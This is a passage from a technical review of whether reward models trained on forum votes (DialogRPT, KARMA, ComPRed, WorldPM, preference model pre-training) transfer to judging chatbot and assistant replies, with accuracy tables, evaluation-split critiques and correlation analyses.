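Kumar and colleagues tested the value of the community name directly. Their dataset, ComPRed, covers 187 subreddits in five subject areas, chosen because they discuss similar subjects but differ in values, norms or specialism. They paired comments using SHP's rule and kept only pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's votes. They also removed pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other, which limits how much a model can use length as a shortcut.

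They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B, a larger model than KARMA's, with and without the subreddit's name in front of the question. The table shows the models' pairwise accuracy on threads not used in training.

| Subject area | Test pairs | Without name | With name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 4,263 | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 6,005 | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| History | 714 | 64.1% | 65.2% |
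| Politics | 6,431 | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 18,412 | 63.3% | 64.5% |

Both replies in a pair come from the same subreddit, so the subreddit's pass rate cancels out and any gain from including its name must come from the community's preferences. The gains are small. For history, the gain is about eight pairs, which could easily be chance. For gender and sexuality, it is about 220 pairs, which is harder to attribute to chance.

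Goyal and colleagues got similar results with a different design. They sampled equal numbers of high and low comments from each subreddit, so again the subreddit's name alone can't predict whether a comment is high or low. Adding the subreddit's name and description to the comment raised the AUC of a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model from 0.65 to 0.66. Adding the parent comment as well raised it to 0.71. KARMA's text-only classifier still has the parent comment as input, which helped more than the subreddit information in this test.

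Goyal and colleagues also compared one model trained on all 15 subreddits with 15 separate models, each trained on a single subreddit. For ModernBERT, their strongest model, the pooled version had an AUC of 0.73 and the separate ones averaged 0.74. They present this as evidence that local training works better, and it did for every type of model they tried. For someone who wants a general-purpose score, the small size of the gap may matter more. The gap was 0.04 with logistic regression, a much simpler method, so a stronger model seems to make up for most of the missing local training.

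The subreddit's name made a bigger difference when Kumar and colleagues trained chat models to write answers. They trained one model with the name and one without, using direct preference optimisation on the same pairs, and asked GPT-4 which answer would get more upvotes in that subreddit. The model trained with the name won 55% (gender and sexuality) to 62% (history) of comparisons. When they gave that model the name of another subreddit, chosen at random from the same subject area, its answers won 41% (politics) to 48% (finance) of comparisons against its answers with the right name.

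They also recruited human raters for eight subreddits and tried to match them to the membership, for example by asking conservatives to rate answers for r/Conservative. Across 717 judgements, raters chose the model with the subreddit name 46.5% of the time and the model without it 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% against 27.6%, while results for the history subreddits were mixed. Raters predicted which answer would get more upvotes in the subreddit, not which they found better, so the results concern local popularity rather than conversational quality.

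One likely reason for the contrast is that commenters know which community they are posting in, so two real comments from the same thread already suit it to some degree. The community's name therefore does little to help a reward model choose between them, but a chat model writing from scratch needs information about its audience. If this is right, accuracy on human-written pairs understates how much a community's preferences matter when a model writes the replies.

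Adding the community's name may have improved reward-model accuracy only slightly because communities mostly agree about which replies are good, or because the text already identifies the community. Kumar and colleagues tested the second explanation by checking whether the name helped their chat model less when the post made the subreddit easy to predict. They found that it helped slightly less. In their regression, each one-unit increase in the log-probability that the prediction model gave to the correct subreddit lowered the log-odds of a win by 0.0234. Raising that subreddit's probability from 1% to 99% would therefore reduce a win rate of 58% to about 55%.

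### What a random 10% can test

All the communities in these experiments appeared in the training data. A classifier trained on thousands of votes from r/personalfinance can recognise a post from there and apply what it learned about those voters. It can also recognise a post from a new community, but it has no votes from that community to draw on. Testing on new communities would therefore separate tastes shared across communities from local tastes memorised in training.

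It is unclear whether KARMA's test included unseen communities. Scott and Roberts report training on 90% of the dataset, about 360,000 examples, and evaluating on held-out comments "spanning a diverse range of subreddits". They don't say whether they split the data by comment, thread or community. They call the test more stringent than earlier work on a single subreddit. It does cover more varied communities, but all of them may also appear in the training data.

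If the test set was a random 10% of the comments, the average community would have about 26 comments in the training set and three in the test set. Threads would also be split between the two sets. The dataset has about five comments per post, and a test comment from a thread of five would share its thread with at least one training comment unless the other four were also in the test set. The chance of that is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

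Siblings matter because replies under the same parent share a threshold, so most of them may get the same label. A classifier that memorised the labels of four replies to the curiosity question could guess the label of the fifth without reading it. The fifth reply may also have appeared in the training inputs as a rival reply to one of the others. The effect could be small in a model that saw each example only once or twice, but the published scores can't rule it out.

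Developers can choose from several stricter splits, which leave different things in common between the training and test data.

| What the developer holds out | What training and test data still share |
|---|---|
| Random comments | Posts, parent comments, communities, period |
| Whole threads | Communities and many of their voters, period |
| Whole communities | Closely related communities, period |
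| Groups of related communities | Reddit's general habits, period |
| Everything after a certain date | Communities and topics |

Splitting by thread is common. Tran and Ostendorf held out 20% of the threads in each subreddit, and Kumar and colleagues held out 2.5%. Goyal and colleagues divided each subreddit's data 80/20. None of these splits holds out an entire community.

Splitting by community is better, but the test can still be too easy. ComPRed has both r/personalfinance and r/PersonalFinanceCanada, as well as r/communism and r/communism101. If one member of such a pair is in the training set, a good result on the other is weak evidence that the model will work on an unfamiliar forum. Holding out a whole group of related communities avoids this. A developer could train on four of ComPRed's five subject areas, test on the fifth, and repeat this for each area.

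A split by date tests whether the score survives new events, new slang and changing membership. *PrefPalette* (2025), which models the preferences of individual subreddits, tests robustness over time. Its own model's accuracy fell by 15.6%, to 69.3%, and the DialogRPT baseline's fell by 24.7%, to 56.2%. Even within Reddit, the passage of time alone can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Goyal and colleagues didn't split by date, because their comments cover only about nine months.

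KARMA would be convenient for trying the stricter splits because Scott and Roberts describe their data and models as public, and all their experiments together took 20 hours on A100 GPUs. Retraining both versions with whole communities held out would also test whether the metadata version leads mainly because it has memorised the habits of particular communities. If so, its lead should shrink or disappear in communities it has never seen. Pairwise accuracy within threads would be the right measure, since a classifier can still raise its AUC by guessing pass rates.

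### Taking a score to another forum

Goyal and colleagues ran DialogRPT on their 15 subreddits without further training, and its AUC averaged 0.59. A pooled logistic regression trained on their own data reached 0.65. They conclude that engagement patterns across Reddit as a whole don't capture what particular communities approve of.

The comparison puts DialogRPT at somewhat of a disadvantage because its training loss did not constrain how scores compare across threads, which is what this AUC measures. Its training comments were also about five years older than the test comments. The result is still a reason for caution about using its raw score as a general rating.

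Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, learned a reward from comments on r/askvet, where people ask veterinary questions, and evaluated it on r/askphilosophy. The comments are real and come from SHP, but the preferences are simulated. They described each comment with 11 numbers, including measures of emotion and offensiveness, several readability formulas and relevance to the post. They then drew 50 random sets of weights to stand for different views of good writing. For each set, the true reward of a comment is the weighted sum of its 11 numbers. A simulated rater chose between two comments using the Bradley–Terry formula that also underlies DialogRPT's loss, with the reward times a constant as the score. They set the constant so that about 95% of the answers agreed with the true reward. The same weights define good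 writing in both forums, so the preferences carry over by construction, and the experiment can't show whether people on r/askphilosophy like the same things as people on r/askvet.

It addresses the narrower question of which pairs of r/askvet comments a researcher should ask raters about to learn a reward that works on r/askphilosophy. Choosing pairs with the philosophy comments in mind worked better than the standard method, which tries to reduce uncertainty about all the weights. The choice of pairs can matter even when tastes are identical. If the veterinary comments hardly differ in readability, the raters' answers reveal little about how much readability matters, and the learned reward may go wrong on philosophy comments that differ widely in readability.

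SHP also contains the real votes from both subreddits, so researchers could run the test that the experiment resembles. They would train one classifier on r/askvet votes and another on an equal number of r/askphilosophy votes, then compare their pairwise accuracy on new r/askphilosophy threads. The difference in accuracy would reflect differences in both the texts and the voters' tastes.

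## Comparing the classifier's scores with human ratings of chatbot replies

Researchers need people to rate chatbot replies to learn whether the classifier's score tracks conversational quality in a chat. A test on r/askphilosophy threads would still compare the classifier's scores with votes.

Researchers usually start with a set of conversations and have one or more chatbots write the next reply. People rate the replies, the classifier scores them without further training, and the researchers calculate the correlation between the scores and the ratings. They then repeat the calculation with a simple baseline in place of the classifier's scores, such as the number of words in the reply. Another common baseline is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model. The classifier counts as transferring only if its scores correlate with the ratings more strongly than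 these baselines do.

Besides Spearman's rank correlation, studies report two other kinds. Pearson's measures how closely scores and ratings follow a straight line. Kendall's tau (τ) is the share of reply pairs that the classifier and the raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

pairwise accuracy = (1 + τ) / 2

so a tau of 0.2 means that they agree on 60% of the pairs.

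### DialogRPT's crowd test

Gao and colleagues showed crowd workers 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same message, and five workers judged each pair, each choosing the reply they would prefer to send or receive. The table shows how often various scores matched the workers' preference.

| Score | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perplexity of the reply given the message | 0.539 |
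| Perplexity of the message given the reply | 0.548 |
| Three engagement scores combined | 0.629 |
| Human-likeness × reply-count score | 0.749 |
| Human-likeness × upvote score | 0.760 |
| Human-likeness × conversation-length score | 0.762 |
| Human-likeness × three engagement scores combined | 0.792 |

The last row is the full DialogRPT ensemble, with its separate classifier for human-likeness.

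The engagement scores alone reached 0.629 (standard error 0.014), well above chance and above both perplexity baselines. So DialogRPT learned something from votes and replies on human comments that also applies to machine-written ones. But the engagement scores' improvement over chance was less than half of the full ensemble's (0.129 versus 0.292).

Human-likeness probably explains most of the rest. Upvotes and reply counts correlate at only 0.35 on Reddit, yet multiplying either score by human-likeness gives nearly the same accuracy. Gao and colleagues don't report the accuracy of human-likeness alone. If it were 0.75, the engagement scores would add only about 0.04. The human-likeness score may also contain some information about votes, because Gao and colleagues trained that classifier to distinguish machine-generated replies from highly rated human comments.

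The paper also gives no result for reply length in the crowd test. That result would have been useful, because on Reddit a rule based on length alone picked the comment with more direct replies 59.5% of the time.

The 0.792 isn't a zero-shot result. To combine the engagement scores, Gao and colleagues fitted three weights to the crowd's choices, using nine tenths of the data to fit and the remaining tenth to test, in rotation. Three weights can't overfit 1,000 pairs by much, but the judges and the question were the same in both parts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the best weights may depend on the test set and the instructions. The fitted combination is

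upvote score + 0.48 × conversation-length score − 0.50 × reply-count score

so a reply loses points if the model expects it to attract many direct answers. Gao and colleagues conclude that the judges disliked replies aimed at too broad an audience. For the message "I love NLP!", the reply "Can anyone recommend a nice review paper?" has the highest reply-count score of their five examples, at 0.687, but its combined score is only 0.26. The reply with the free textbook gets 0.65. This makes sense for a private chat, where there is no "anyone" to ask. But the reply-count and conversation-length signals are so similar that fitting can easily produce large weights with opposite signs, so the negative weight may not mean much by itself.

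### Why the engagement scores need help

Gao and colleagues also tested whether each model could pick a real reply to a Reddit message over a random comment from elsewhere. The three engagement models were right only 51% to 53% of the time.

This follows from the training data, in which each pair of comments consisted of real replies to the same message. Both were usually on topic, so the model could learn to rank them without learning to recognize off-topic replies. A reply that offers a free textbook might score well under "I love NLP!" and almost as well under "My dog died this morning". This hardly matters on Reddit, because few people post off-topic replies, but the chatbots of 2020 regularly produced them.

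The best-known evidence that DialogRPT generalises comes from a version of this task. Gao and colleagues took conversations from DailyDialog (everyday conversations written for research), Twitter and PersonaChat (in which two people with assigned personas get to know each other). For each conversation, DialogRPT had to pick the real next reply from 20 candidates. The other 19 were random replies, so guessing would be right 5% of the time.

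| Dataset | DialogRPT | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 62.1% | 45.7% |
| Twitter | 54.8% | 44.0% |
| PersonaChat | 47.9% | 44.9% |

The best baseline on all three datasets was the perplexity of the message given the reply. DialogRPT beat it on each dataset without being trained on any of them, though only narrowly on PersonaChat.

However, according to the documentation for the released code, Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT*, these tests used only the model that Gao and colleagues had trained to tell a message's real replies from random ones. That task doesn't involve engagement. If someone in DailyDialog actually answered "Me too!", then "Me too!" is the correct choice, however dull it is. The results are good evidence that a sense of relevance learned on Reddit carries over to other conversations, but not that the upvote model does.

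At least one team used DialogRPT in a live chatbot without its engagement scores. *Proto* (Saha, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes a chatbot for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which members of the public talk to the entries and rate them. The chatbot generated several candidate replies and chose among them using two models, one of which was the human-likeness part of DialogRPT.

### Checks by other researchers

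*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) tested 23 automatic metrics on ten sets of human-rated replies. DialogRPT's results varied widely.

| Conversations (name of rated set) | Source of the replies | What people rated | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog (PredictiveEngage) | Older recurrent network, and people | Single replies | 0.489 |
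| DailyDialog (HolisticEval) | Older recurrent network | Coherence of single replies | 0.283 |
| EmpatheticDialogues (GRADE) | Transformer models | Single replies | 0.211 |
| Twitter (DSTC6) | Older recurrent networks | Single replies | 0.170 |
| ConvAI2 (GRADE) | Transformer models, including DialoGPT | Single replies | 0.137 |
| TopicalChat (USR) | Transformer models | Single replies | 0.120 |
| DailyDialog (GRADE) | Transformer models | Single replies | 0.000 |
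| PersonaChat (USR) | Mixture of older models | Single replies | −0.064 |
| FED | Meena and Mitsuku | Single replies | −0.118 |
| FED | Meena and Mitsuku | Whole dialogues | −0.221 |
| DSTC9 | Plato, DialoGPT and others | Whole dialogues | 0.076 |
| DSTC9 | Plato, DialoGPT and others | Whole systems (averages) | 0.685 |

Meena was a large neural chatbot from Google and Mitsuku a hand-scripted one. The FED set also includes conversations between people.

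*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) examines whether metrics like DialogRPT are better than length and perplexity at predicting human ratings. It defines a "spurious correlate" as a feature that tracks human ratings in the usual test data but would not in a carefully built test set. Length is a candidate because it is measured without looking at the conversation, and a good and a bad reply can easily have the same number of words. The table gives Spearman correlations between DialogRPT's score and each of the other quantities.

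| Dataset | Human ratings | Reply length | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | −0.033 | 0.086 | −0.017 |
| TopicalChat | 0.117 | 0.272 | −0.011 |
| DailyDialog | 0.025 | 0.359 | −0.182 |

On all three datasets, DialogRPT's score was more closely related to length than to the ratings. On TopicalChat, a simple combination of length and perplexity agreed with the ratings significantly better than any trained metric, including DialogRPT.

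The 0.359 correlation with reply length shows that DialogRPT's scores vary systematically on DailyDialog, but this variation is almost unrelated to the raters' judgments. The correlation doesn't prove that DialogRPT counts words, since longer replies may have other properties that it has learned to score highly.

These two studies are not fully independent. Durmus and colleagues used the code from Yeh and colleagues, and probably the same rated replies. For instance, the Spearman correlation for a metric called USL-H on DailyDialog is 0.093 in one study and 0.094 in the other. It is safer to treat the three results from Durmus and colleagues as a second analysis of data already in the larger table.

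Both papers also describe the DialogRPT score they tested as a combination of several models, and Yeh and colleagues explicitly include human-likeness. So we can't attribute the results, good or bad, to the engagement scores alone. The 0.489 is particularly hard to interpret because that set mixes replies by people with replies by a weak chatbot, and one part of DialogRPT learned to tell human replies from machine ones.

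Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, examined each quality separately, using 100 DailyDialog conversations with nine replies each and 60 Topical-Chat conversations with six replies each. The table shows Kendall's tau against the human ratings for each quality.

| Score | Rated quality | DailyDialog | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
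| DialogRPT, engagement scores only | Content | −0.008 | 0.156 |
| DialogRPT, real or random | Relevance | 0.162 | 0.075 |
| DialogRPT, human or machine | Naturalness | −0.082 | 0.120 |
| DialogRPT, full ensemble | Overall | 0.016 | 0.184 |
| UniEval | Overall | 0.349 | 0.487 |
| GPT-4o with a rating prompt | Overall | 0.562 | 0.616 |

UniEval is a 2022 metric that scores a reply using yes-or-no questions about it, and GPT-4o is a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024. Excluding ties, the full DialogRPT ensemble matches the raters on about 51% of DailyDialog pairs, and GPT-4o on about 78%. On Topical-Chat, the figures are 59% and 81%.

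On their own, the engagement scores don't predict the human ratings on DailyDialog and predict them only weakly on Topical-Chat. This may be an unfair test, because Vasselli and colleagues used ratings of content, and a reply can be engaging without having much content. But the full ensemble predicts the overall ratings hardly any better.

### Why the results differ so much

The three DailyDialog sets in the larger table make a useful comparison because their conversations come from the same source. DialogRPT's correlation with human ratings falls from 0.489 on a mixture of recurrent-network and human replies to 0.283 on recurrent-network replies alone, and to zero on replies by better models. Ranking two sensible sentences is much harder than telling a sensible sentence from nonsense. Durmus and colleagues give the extreme example of a test set containing only professional writing and ungrammatical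 nonsense, on which a grammar checker would look like an excellent judge of dialogue.

They found the same pattern in ratings of 16 automatic summarization systems. A metric called DAE, which estimates whether a summary is faithful to its source article, ranked 80% of all pairs of systems correctly. Among the systems that were both faithful and good at rephrasing, it ranked only 38% of pairs correctly, worse than guessing.

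Chatbot quality can't be the whole explanation, though. DialogRPT did badly on PersonaChat, where the replies came from relatively simple models, and better on EmpatheticDialogues, where they came from stronger ones.

Another reason may be that the raters judged different things. The HolisticEval raters judged coherence, while the crowd workers in DialogRPT's own test chose which reply they would rather send or receive. People could easily prefer a joke that ignores the question, yet rate it as incoherent. Yeh and colleagues suspect that even "coherent" means different things in different datasets, since some metrics did well on coherence in HolisticEval but poorly in FED.

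Yeh et al. and Durmus et al. both calculate a single correlation across all conversations. This also puts DialogRPT at a disadvantage, because its training didn't determine how scores from different conversations compare.

| Conversation | Reply | Classifier's score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| A | 2 | 0.3 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |

The classifier scores the better reply higher in both conversations, which is all a developer needs to choose between replies. But it ranks all four pairs of replies from different conversations in the wrong order, so the pooled tau is (2 − 4) / 6 = −0.33.

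This may explain part of the gap between the 0.792 in the crowd test, where judges compared replies to the same message, and the weak correlations elsewhere. Researchers could easily check this on the rated sets that have several replies per conversation by calculating tau within each conversation and averaging the results. Until someone does, the low correlations are weaker evidence than they appear to be against using DialogRPT to choose between replies in the same conversation. This doesn't weaken the evidence against using its raw score to compare replies from different conversations.

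#### Whole dialogues and whole systems

DialogRPT scores a single reply, so a rating of a whole dialogue differs from what it learned to predict. A bot can write ten lively replies in a row and still contradict itself or ask the same question twice.

Context length doesn't explain DialogRPT's poor results on FED, because Yeh and colleagues found that its correlation with human ratings rose as the context got longer. This is despite DialogRPT not being trained on contexts as long as the average one in FED (87 words) or DSTC9 (232 words). According to the code documentation from Microsoft Research, training used at most 50 tokens (words or parts of words) per example and cut off the beginning of anything longer.

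DialogRPT's highest correlation, 0.685 on DSTC9, is for whole systems and isn't directly comparable with its other results. Yeh and colleagues averaged the scores and the ratings for each chatbot, then correlated the averages. On the same data, the correlation for individual dialogues was 0.076.

Both figures can be right. Suppose that differences between chatbots account for 10% of the variation in scores and 10% of the variation in ratings, and that the chatbots' true averages correlate at 0.7. Suppose also that scores and ratings are uncorrelated among dialogues from the same chatbot. The correlation across individual dialogues would then be 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Averaging over 200 dialogues per chatbot would remove nearly all of the variation within each chatbot's dialogues, so the measured averages would correlate at about 0.67.

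So the DSTC9 results are what we would expect from a score that separates better chatbots from worse ones but doesn't reliably rank replies by the same chatbot. Such a score might be useful for a leaderboard. A developer who wants to choose between several replies from the same assistant, or to train it, needs a score that ranks those replies.

There were also few systems to compare. Yeh and colleagues say that DSTC9 has 20 systems and DSTC6 has 11, but their significance marks fit better if the two counts are swapped. They mark a correlation of 0.566 on DSTC9 as not significant, though with 20 systems any correlation above about 0.44 would be significant. With 11 systems, the 95% confidence interval around 0.685 runs from about 0.14 to 0.91. Two of the other datasets had only two systems each, so the correlation could only be 1 or −1, and DialogRPT got 1 on one dataset and −1 on the other.

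#### Small samples

Some of the spread is noise. The PersonaChat set has 240 rated replies, so its correlation of −0.064 is compatible with values from about −0.19 to 0.06. TopicalChat has 300, and its correlation of 0.120 is compatible with values from just above zero to about 0.23.

The classifier's correlation of −0.221 with human ratings of whole dialogues on FED is statistically significant, but Yeh and colleagues mark another metric's Spearman correlation of 0.155 with the same ratings as not significant. That second result implies that there were at most about 160 dialogues, so the classifier's true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.36 to −0.07. This doesn't show that people dislike engaging chatbots.

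The most precise figure is the 0.170 correlation with human ratings on Twitter, which is based on 40,000 rated replies. Even if many of these replies share a context, the correlation is clearly positive and small. Twitter is also the dataset most like Reddit, and DialogRPT did about as well there as several metrics that easily beat it elsewhere. One of them, USR, scored 0.184 on Twitter but 0.440 on PersonaChat, where DialogRPT scored −0.064. This fits the idea that a score trained on forum votes carries over better to another public platform than to a conversation between two people, though one dataset can't establish it.

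### Is DialogRPT too old to judge by?

One possible objection is that these tests used old technology. Each DialogRPT model has about 355 million parameters and uses the architecture of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Gao and colleagues trained the models on Reddit comments from 2011 and 2012. KARMA's reward model is roughly three times as large and builds on a much better language model, so it might detect an off-topic reply without a separate classifier.

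However, age and size don't explain DialogRPT's results relative to its competitors well. USL-H also dates from 2020 and builds on BERT, a language model from 2018. It learned to recognize valid and fitting replies from only the text of DailyDialog conversations, without votes. On PersonaChat, which neither model was trained on, USL-H's scores had a correlation of 0.495 with human ratings.

Reddit text doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. DEB, another 2020 metric, started from BERT and was trained on a large collection of Reddit conversations, then on hand-written examples of relevant replies and deceptively irrelevant ones. It scored 0.426 on ConvAI2 and 0.337 on the GRADE version of DailyDialog, while DialogRPT scored 0.137 and zero. The most obvious difference is that DEB was trained to recognise a fitting reply, while DialogRPT was trained mostly to predict which of two fitting replies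 would be more popular.

This suggests a better defence of the engagement scores. The raters in these studies were mostly judging chatbots that often failed to make sense, which gave metrics that detect nonsense a large advantage. Current assistants rarely write off-topic or ungrammatical replies. Choosing between replies that all make sense is more like choosing between two real Reddit comments, which DialogRPT was trained to do. A forum-trained score could therefore agree with raters better on current assistants than it did on the chatbots of 2020.

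The existing results give this argument little support. DialogRPT's correlation fell as the chatbots improved across the three DailyDialog sets. On FED, which has some of the strongest chatbots in these tests, its correlation for single replies was negative but barely significant, and the rank correlation (−0.086) wasn't significant. USL-H and DEB also had lower correlations there than on most other single-reply sets, but theirs were still positive, at 0.201 and 0.230. When Yeh and colleagues looked separately at chatbots that write their own replies, as assistants do, DialogRPT's correlation was −0.082.

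But the full ensemble isn't a fair test of the argument, because its human-likeness part learned to spot the mistakes of DialoGPT, a 2019 model. Better chatbots make different mistakes, so this part may have become useless or misleading while the engagement scores stayed reliable. Vasselli and colleagues tested the engagement scores separately and compared them with the judgments of a much newer model, but the replies in their two datasets date from 2020 or earlier, so their results can't show how a forum-trained score would rank replies from a current assistant.

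Replies from current assistants would also differ in ways that hardly mattered with the older chatbots. Two assistants might answer the question about falling tomato seedlings in equally fluent and friendly prose, but one might recommend a stronger lamp for a plant with stem rot. A rater who knows about seedlings would prefer the other answer. A larger classifier might be able to score that answer higher, but training on votes would lead it to do so only if the Reddit voters had also known about stem rot.

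## Fine-tuning a forum-trained model on assistant preferences

The tests of DialogRPT used its scores without fine-tuning the model first. A developer can also train a model on forum votes and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of comparisons between an assistant's replies. Training on votes might be a useful first stage even if a model trained only on votes is poor at scoring an assistant's replies.

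Suppose forum training has taught a model to recognise both jokes and correct answers, and to score both highly. When a chat user asks a practical question, the model would give the joke and the answer similar scores and would often prefer the joke. A few hundred comparisons from chat users might be enough to teach it to score the joke lower. A model without forum training would have to learn to recognise both jokes and correct answers from the same comparisons.

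Researchers measure the value of the forum stage by training two models that differ only in whether they had it:

gain(n) = accuracy with forum training − accuracy without it, each after n comparisons from the target

With no target comparisons, the model without forum training performs at chance, so gain(0) is the forum-trained model's zero-shot advantage over chance. If the gain shrinks to zero as n grows, forum training saved labelling costs but didn't produce a better final model. A negative gain means the developer would have done better to skip forum training.

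### The first experiments

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the extra stage in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) and called it preference model pre-training.

About 70% of the training pairs, 5.8 million, came from Stack Exchange and used the logarithmic vote labels. Another 1.1 million came from a hand-picked list of subreddits, such as askscience and changemyview. The two conversations in a Reddit pair differed only in the last comment, and the one with more upvotes counted as better. The last 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia and did not use engagement data. Each consisted of a passage before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism.

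Askell and colleagues then fine-tuned models of up to 52 billion parameters on other tasks. The models had to choose the better of two summaries, pick the sensible ending for a passage (HellaSwag) and make several kinds of moral judgement. After 500 pairs from the target task, the combined pre-training had clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters, but not smaller ones. After 5,000 pairs it still helped the large models, though less. Each of the three sources helped on a variety of tasks. The paper plots these gains by source without giving numbers.

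None of the tasks was a conversation with an assistant. The summarization task came closest, because language models wrote many of the summaries and people compared them.

Training on votes alone did not help much. When Askell and colleagues trained a model only on which text in a pair was better, it did well after a small number of target comparisons but eventually fell behind a model that had skipped this training. They fixed this by also training the model to predict the words of the better text. Word prediction without the preferences gave roughly the same results as skipping the training entirely, so the preferences contributed something. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained on preferences alone learns trivial shortcuts, such as length and word frequencies.

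They also found that pre-training on coarse labels transferred better than pre-training on rankings. They trained the model to tag the better text in each pair "GOOD" and the worse one "BAD", instead of scoring one above the other. This raised accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points more than ranking did after 500 target pairs, and 2 points more after 5,000.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning has to undo the forum's ranking wherever the target's ranking differs. They tested this with 676 two-letter symbols in a random order. They pre-trained models on versions of the order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, then fine-tuned them on the original. The more swaps there were, the more slowly the models learned the original order, and with enough swaps they did worse than a model that started from scratch. Pre-training on a forum whose voters rank replies very differently from chat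 users could therefore be worse than not pre-training at all.

KARMA's label is also binary, but Askell's tags come in pairs, one good and one bad from the same thread, so the thread's popularity can't predict which tag a comment gets.

In another experiment, Askell and colleagues replaced the worse comment in each Reddit pair with one written by a language model. Pre-training on these pairs transferred much better to HellaSwag, where a machine wrote all the wrong endings, and somewhat better to the summaries. On the moral judgements, where people wrote everything, the results were mixed. This is an easy way to show a reward model the mistakes that machines make, but the model may learn to recognise human writing instead of good replies.

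Anthropic later used the method for assistants. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), all of its preference models were trained on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia data before being trained on human feedback about assistant dialogues. Because none of them skipped the first stage, comparing them doesn't reveal how much it helped. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar sequence for Alibaba's Qwen models and reports that the pre-trained preference model generalised well to unfamiliar data.

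### Three forums as judges of assistants

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how well training on forum votes carries over to assistants, both with and without fine-tuning. They took 800,000 pairs of replies each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, and trained a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model on each set. They drew each pair at random from the replies to a single post and counted the reply with more net votes as better. On Stack Exchange, they counted the asker's acceptance of a reply as one extra upvote.

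The table shows the models' pairwise accuracy, in percent, before any training on assistant data. For comparison, it also includes ArmoRM, an existing open reward model, and models trained on only part of Stack Exchange.

| Training data | Chatbot Arena users' choices | RMB | Correct answers | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, all boards | 62.8 | 76.7 | 62.1 | 72.5 | 84.4 |
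| Programming board only | 63.3 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 74.9 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics board only | 62.9 | 75.0 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| The 170 or so other boards | 62.7 | 76.2 | 62.0 | 72.3 | 85.7 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 60.7 | 77.0 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 66.1 | 57.7 | 60.9 | 69.0 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 72.3 | 64.3 | 75.4 | 89.8 |

The first column uses judgements from Chatbot Arena, a website where people act as chat users by writing a prompt and choosing between two assistants' replies. RMB uses GPT-4 judgements that people have checked. The column for correct answers averages five tests that pair a correct reply with an incorrect one. The last two columns mostly use pairs in which one reply has a known fault, such as a bug or a factual error.

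The Stack Exchange model did surprisingly well on the users' choices. Wang and colleagues also trained 7B models on assistant preferences without a forum stage. These models reached 62.1% with 7,000 assistant pairs, 60.9% with a different set of 100,000, and 65.5% with a third set of 800,000. So 800,000 pairs of Stack Exchange votes were about as useful as the two smaller assistant datasets, but less useful than the one of equal size.

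The Reddit model did much worse, beating chance on users' choices by 5.1 points, compared with 12.8 for the Stack Exchange model. The replies came from far better chatbots than those in the DialogRPT tests, so the age of the chatbots doesn't explain why Reddit votes do poorly. But Wang and colleagues don't describe any correction for posting time, and they don't say whether they selected subreddits, as Askell's team and the makers of SHP did. Choosing Reddit pairs more carefully might improve the result.

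The choice of test also matters. The Reddit-trained model scored 8 points higher than the Quora-trained model on RewardBench, but 5 points lower on Chatbot Arena users' choices. This may be because Quora voters and Chatbot Arena users both like long, polished answers. Length doesn't help on RewardBench, where the better reply is by design similar in length to the worse one or shorter.

### SteamSHP and RewardBench

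SteamSHP is a reward model that Stanford researchers trained on Reddit votes from SHP and, according to SHP's documentation, on Anthropic's comparisons of how helpful an assistant's replies were. We therefore can't use its results on assistant replies to judge how well training on Reddit votes alone transfers.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 80 models, including SteamSHP. The benchmark has four main categories: ordinary chat, hard chat (trick questions and subtly wrong replies), safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code). The paper's 20 leading open models, which have overall scores from 72.1 to 89.0, don't include SteamSHP.

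The benchmark also has a section of older test sets, which counts half as much as each main category. Two of these sets, SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness data, come from the same sources as SteamSHP's training pairs, so a good score on them would show that SteamSHP had learned its training task, not that its scoring transfers to other data.

Wang's Reddit model is a cleaner test because it was trained without assistant comparisons. It scored 77.0% on RewardBench, but many of the benchmark's pairs are fairly easy. In one part of the chat category, the better replies come from GPT-4 Turbo and the worse ones from Alpaca 7B, a small early model. Lambert and colleagues say they built most pairs semi-automatically and checked them by hand, so the benchmark contains little direct data on human preferences. The Reddit model could often reject a reply with a clear fault, but it was barely better than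 chance at predicting which of two replies a user had chosen.

### Are preferences "domain-agnostic"?

Wang and colleagues conclude from the results for three parts of Stack Exchange that human preferences are "domain-agnostic". A model trained only on votes about mathematics predicted Chatbot Arena users' choices as well as one trained on every board. Scores for the three parts differ by at most 0.6 points on those choices and at most 2.7 on any of the tests.

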